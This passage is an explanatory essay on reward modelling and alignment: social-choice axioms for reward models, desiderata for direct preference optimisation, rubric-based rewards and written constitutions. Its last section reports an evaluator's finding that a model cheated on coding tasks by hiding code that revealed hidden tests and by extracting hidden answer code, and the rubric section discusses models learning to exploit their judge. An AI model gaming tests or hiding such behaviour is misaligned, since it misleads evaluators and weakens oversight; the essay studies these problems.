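The best-fitting weights are about 0.34 for length and 0.19 for accuracy, which give C a higher reward than D. To rank D above C, accuracy would need more than twice the weight of length. Minimizing the loss doesn't produce such weights, because C and D are so similar that ranking them correctly hardly reduces the loss, while the comparisons with A and B involve much larger differences. The result also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the majority's weights would have produced the majority's ranking.

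Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with any convex loss of the kind developers would normally use. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but say that the corrected proof still establishes the theorem.

The theorem does not establish how often such violations occur or how serious they are. In the example, D's reward is only 0.0024 lower than C's. With λ = 0.1, this makes D about 2% less likely relative to C than it was before training, which few users would notice. The red answer affects far more people, but it violates an axiom that is easier to dispute.

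### Rules that satisfy the axioms

Replacing the annotators' votes with the majority's choice restores pairwise majority consistency. But a rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair treats a unanimous preference the same as a narrow one, and Ge and colleagues prove that no such rule can guarantee Pareto optimality if it has to output a weighted sum of features.

Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, first discards every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some weighted sum could put in that place. In the example, A beats three other answers by majority vote, B two, D one and C none. The weights 1 and 3 give this order, so the rule returns A, B, D, C.

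The rule satisfies both axioms and two others, which require that a majority's first choice wins and that a winner keeps its place if an annotator ranks it higher. It fails separability, which requires that two groups that each produce the same ranking also produce it when combined. Choosing the weighted sum that disagrees with the fewest votes satisfies separability but not Pareto optimality, and adding Pareto optimality as a constraint makes that rule fail separability. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and offer them as a way to compare methods, not as a method that outperforms RLHF.

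*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that Pareto optimality, the axiom on unanimous preferences, can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether a polynomial of any fixed degree or a network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and limits on its weights. Choosing the comparisons more carefully can help. If the reward is a weighted sum, Pareto optimality holds under suitable assumptions when the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. That would rule out a pair as similar as C and D. Real data are unlikely to be so regular, and even then pairwise majority consistency can fail.

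Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as given and measure how far the reward has to depart from a weighted sum to satisfy the axioms. They add a separate correction to each answer's score and keep the total correction as small as possible. The corrections can't help with new answers, because each belongs to one answer in the data. So they also developed a method that penalises the weighted sum itself for violations. On a real dataset that records each annotator's choices, it produced only 16.12% fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry fit.

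Other desiderata lead to different rules. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers rules under which annotators can't gain by misreporting their preferences. Its main example is a rule that follows the preferences of one annotator chosen at random, which few people would consider fair to the others. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the economist Amartya Sen's theorem that a rule which accepts all possible preferences and respects unanimous ones can protect the individual rights of at most one person.

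Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model can have every desired property while the language model trained on it lacks them, so satisfying the axioms does not guarantee that the language model behaves well. The axioms apply to the ranking of answers, but users see the answers that the trained model produces.

### Desiderata for direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the optimal model in reverse. If a model π is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

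r(y) = λ · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant.

The constant cancels because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards. Developers can therefore put this expression into the loss and train the language model directly to fit the annotators' choices.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proposes three desiderata for such losses. The paper defines the target as a model in which each answer's probability is proportional to its Bradley–Terry strength. For example, if three possible answers have target probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, people prefer the first to the second two thirds of the time.

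The first desideratum, preservation, is that training should improve the model where it is poor without making it worse where it is already right. Suppose the reference model already matches the target on one prompt and chooses among the three answers at random on another. The optimal DPO model then has these probabilities, in per cent.

| Reference model | Target | DPO, λ = 1 | DPO, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
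| Matches the target | 60 / 30 / 10 | 78 / 20 / 2 | 65 / 28 / 7 |
| Chooses at random | 60 / 30 / 10 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 40 / 34 / 26 |

With λ = 1, DPO matches the target exactly on the second prompt but makes the model worse on the first. A higher λ does less damage on the first prompt but leaves the model far from the target on the second. Hu and colleagues prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO, has this trade-off because these losses pull the model towards the reference model equally strongly on every prompt.

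Interpolation requires the optimal model to move from the target to the reference model as λ rises from its lowest value to its highest. With DPO, a very low λ gives the most popular answer a probability of 100% instead of 60%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that whether this is a fault depends on the task. Someone naming a cat may appreciate variety, but someone asking for the boiling point of ethanol wants the best answer every time.

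The third desideratum is that the justification for a loss should still hold under the constraints of real training. The derivation of DPO assumes that the language model can take any form and that training finds the exact optimum. In practice, developers stop training early or penalise large weights. Many datasets contain only one comparison per prompt, and the exact DPO optimum then ignores the reference model. Stopping early prevents this, but DPO and RLHF are no longer equivalent under such constraints. In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues added the same penalty to both, and the two trained models differed more as the penalty grew.

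Their loss, TYPO, has one term that matches the model's probabilities to people's choices and another that keeps the model close to the reference model. Where the reference model is already right, both terms favour keeping the model the same as the reference. TYPO satisfies all three desiderata, but Hu and colleagues designed it to satisfy them, so this is weak evidence that it produces better models. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) later restated the case against DPO and proposed another framework, EXPO, that avoids DPO's change of variables.

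### Marking answers against a rubric

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. A medical answer has to meet several requirements at once, and some of them are matters of judgement. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each question. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is

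r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. This is the sum of desiderata from the vacuum-cleaner example, now used to train a model.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' training questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is calculated as 780 units, but the recommended dose is about 150 because correcting too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the right formula and recommending the safe dose) weighted 1.0 each, three important ones weighted 0.7 each, one optional one weighted 0.3, and one about a common mistake weighted 0.9. The weights add up to 5.3.

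Suppose an answer meets every criterion except the safe dose. It shows the calculation and warns against correcting too quickly, but recommends 400 units, and it scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. A short answer that gives only the formula and the right dose scores 2/5.3 = 0.38. As with the robot that got stranded, the sum lets an answer make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting others.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score out of ten. This method gave the best results overall, but it leaves the judge to weight the criteria, so a developer can't see how the judge traded one against another.

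A model with seven billion parameters was trained on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Other language models used reference answers to write the rubrics, which usually had 7 to 20 criteria each. The best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on a judge's marks without a rubric on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

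Gunjal and colleagues propose four desiderata for rubrics: a rubric should draw on expert knowledge, cover all aspects of a good answer, reflect how much each criterion matters, and contain only criteria that a judge can check in isolation. Their experiments let us test whether following some of these leads to better models. The scores below are from 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training.

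| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Using reference answers helped, which supports the first desideratum. In a separate comparison, rubrics with only essential criteria scored 34.9% and full rubrics scored 37.2%, which supports broad coverage. Full rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8%. That difference is small and may be due to chance, but it does not support the desideratum on importance.

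### Learning the subject or learning the judge

A model trained on a judge's scores can raise them by giving better answers or by learning what the judge mistakes for better answers. Gunjal and colleagues warn that reward models fitted to comparisons often reward superficial features such as length and formatting. A rubric makes it harder to exploit such mistakes because the judge has to look for particular content, but the model can still learn to mention every rubric item without understanding any of them.

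The HealthBench results can't fully separate these explanations because the same model, GPT-4o mini, graded answers in both training and the test. The models trained without rubrics also learned from a judge's marks, so the shared judge doesn't by itself explain why rubrics did better. GPQA-Diamond is a better check because its questions have fixed answers, so a response can't raise its score by persuading a judge. The gain there was 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench, but the two tests cover different subjects, so the difference doesn't show how much of the HealthBench gain came from learning what the judge scores highly.

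A more direct test would follow one model through training and compare the judge's marks with an independent measure, such as marks from doctors who don't see the rubric. If the judge's marks keep rising after the doctors' marks have stopped rising, the model is learning to exploit the judge. Testing only the final model could miss this, because the model may have improved early in training and exploited the judge for the rest.

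Rubrics can also catch errors that an automatic check of the final answer misses. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument even when the answer is right. It also reports that training with automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than training with either alone.

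### Written principles

A rubric usually applies to one question. Some developers also write a constitution, a set of general principles for all of a model's answers. As Hollender and Kraiczy describe it, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first asked annotators to judge answers by how helpful, honest and harmless they were. Its later method, Constitutional AI, used written principles to guide comparisons between answers, and training then favoured the kinds of answers that won.

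Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Pareto optimality requires that an answer better than another on all three get a higher reward. The axiom matters more here than with human annotators because it applies only when all voters agree, which happens often with three principles but rarely with hundreds of people.

Suppose a principle that answers should be informative decides two thirds of the comparisons in the table of four answers, and a principle that they should be brief decides the rest. The reward model will again wrongly score C above D. A developer who read only the constitution would not expect this, because D is better by both principles.

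When principles conflict, someone has to decide which one matters more. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself made by combining people's views, and that applying it still requires discretion. A rubric with numerical weights at least makes that decision visible. With a constitution, the trade-off may depend on which comparisons the developers collect and how the judges making those comparisons interpret the principles.

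### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

The requirements an evaluator leaves out of a score can matter as much as those it includes. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

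METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends on how METR counts such attempts.

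| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR's usual rule gives the most plausible figure, but it assumes that a model that cheated couldn't have solved the task honestly. The model may have cheated because it was easier.

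The automatic scoring checks whether a submission passes the tests. METR also wants the model to pass by solving the task, a desideratum that people apply to the model's behaviour afterwards. While solving the task was the best way for models to pass, the two standards gave similar results, so it mattered little that the score included only the first. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes passed the tests without solving the task, and its estimates under the two standards differ by a factor of more than 20.

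Writing the missing requirement into the instructions would help somewhat. METR believes the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so the measured rate may partly reflect the instructions. But a list of forbidden strategies covers only those someone has thought of, and an evaluator still has to detect violations. If some cheating went undetected, even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high.

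METR instead relied on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the general trend in AI progress. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR states that this did not change its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed to cheat much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected cheating is itself a score, and METR says that checking whether a low rate reflects less cheating or better hiding would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Evaluators don't normally have that access before a model's release.
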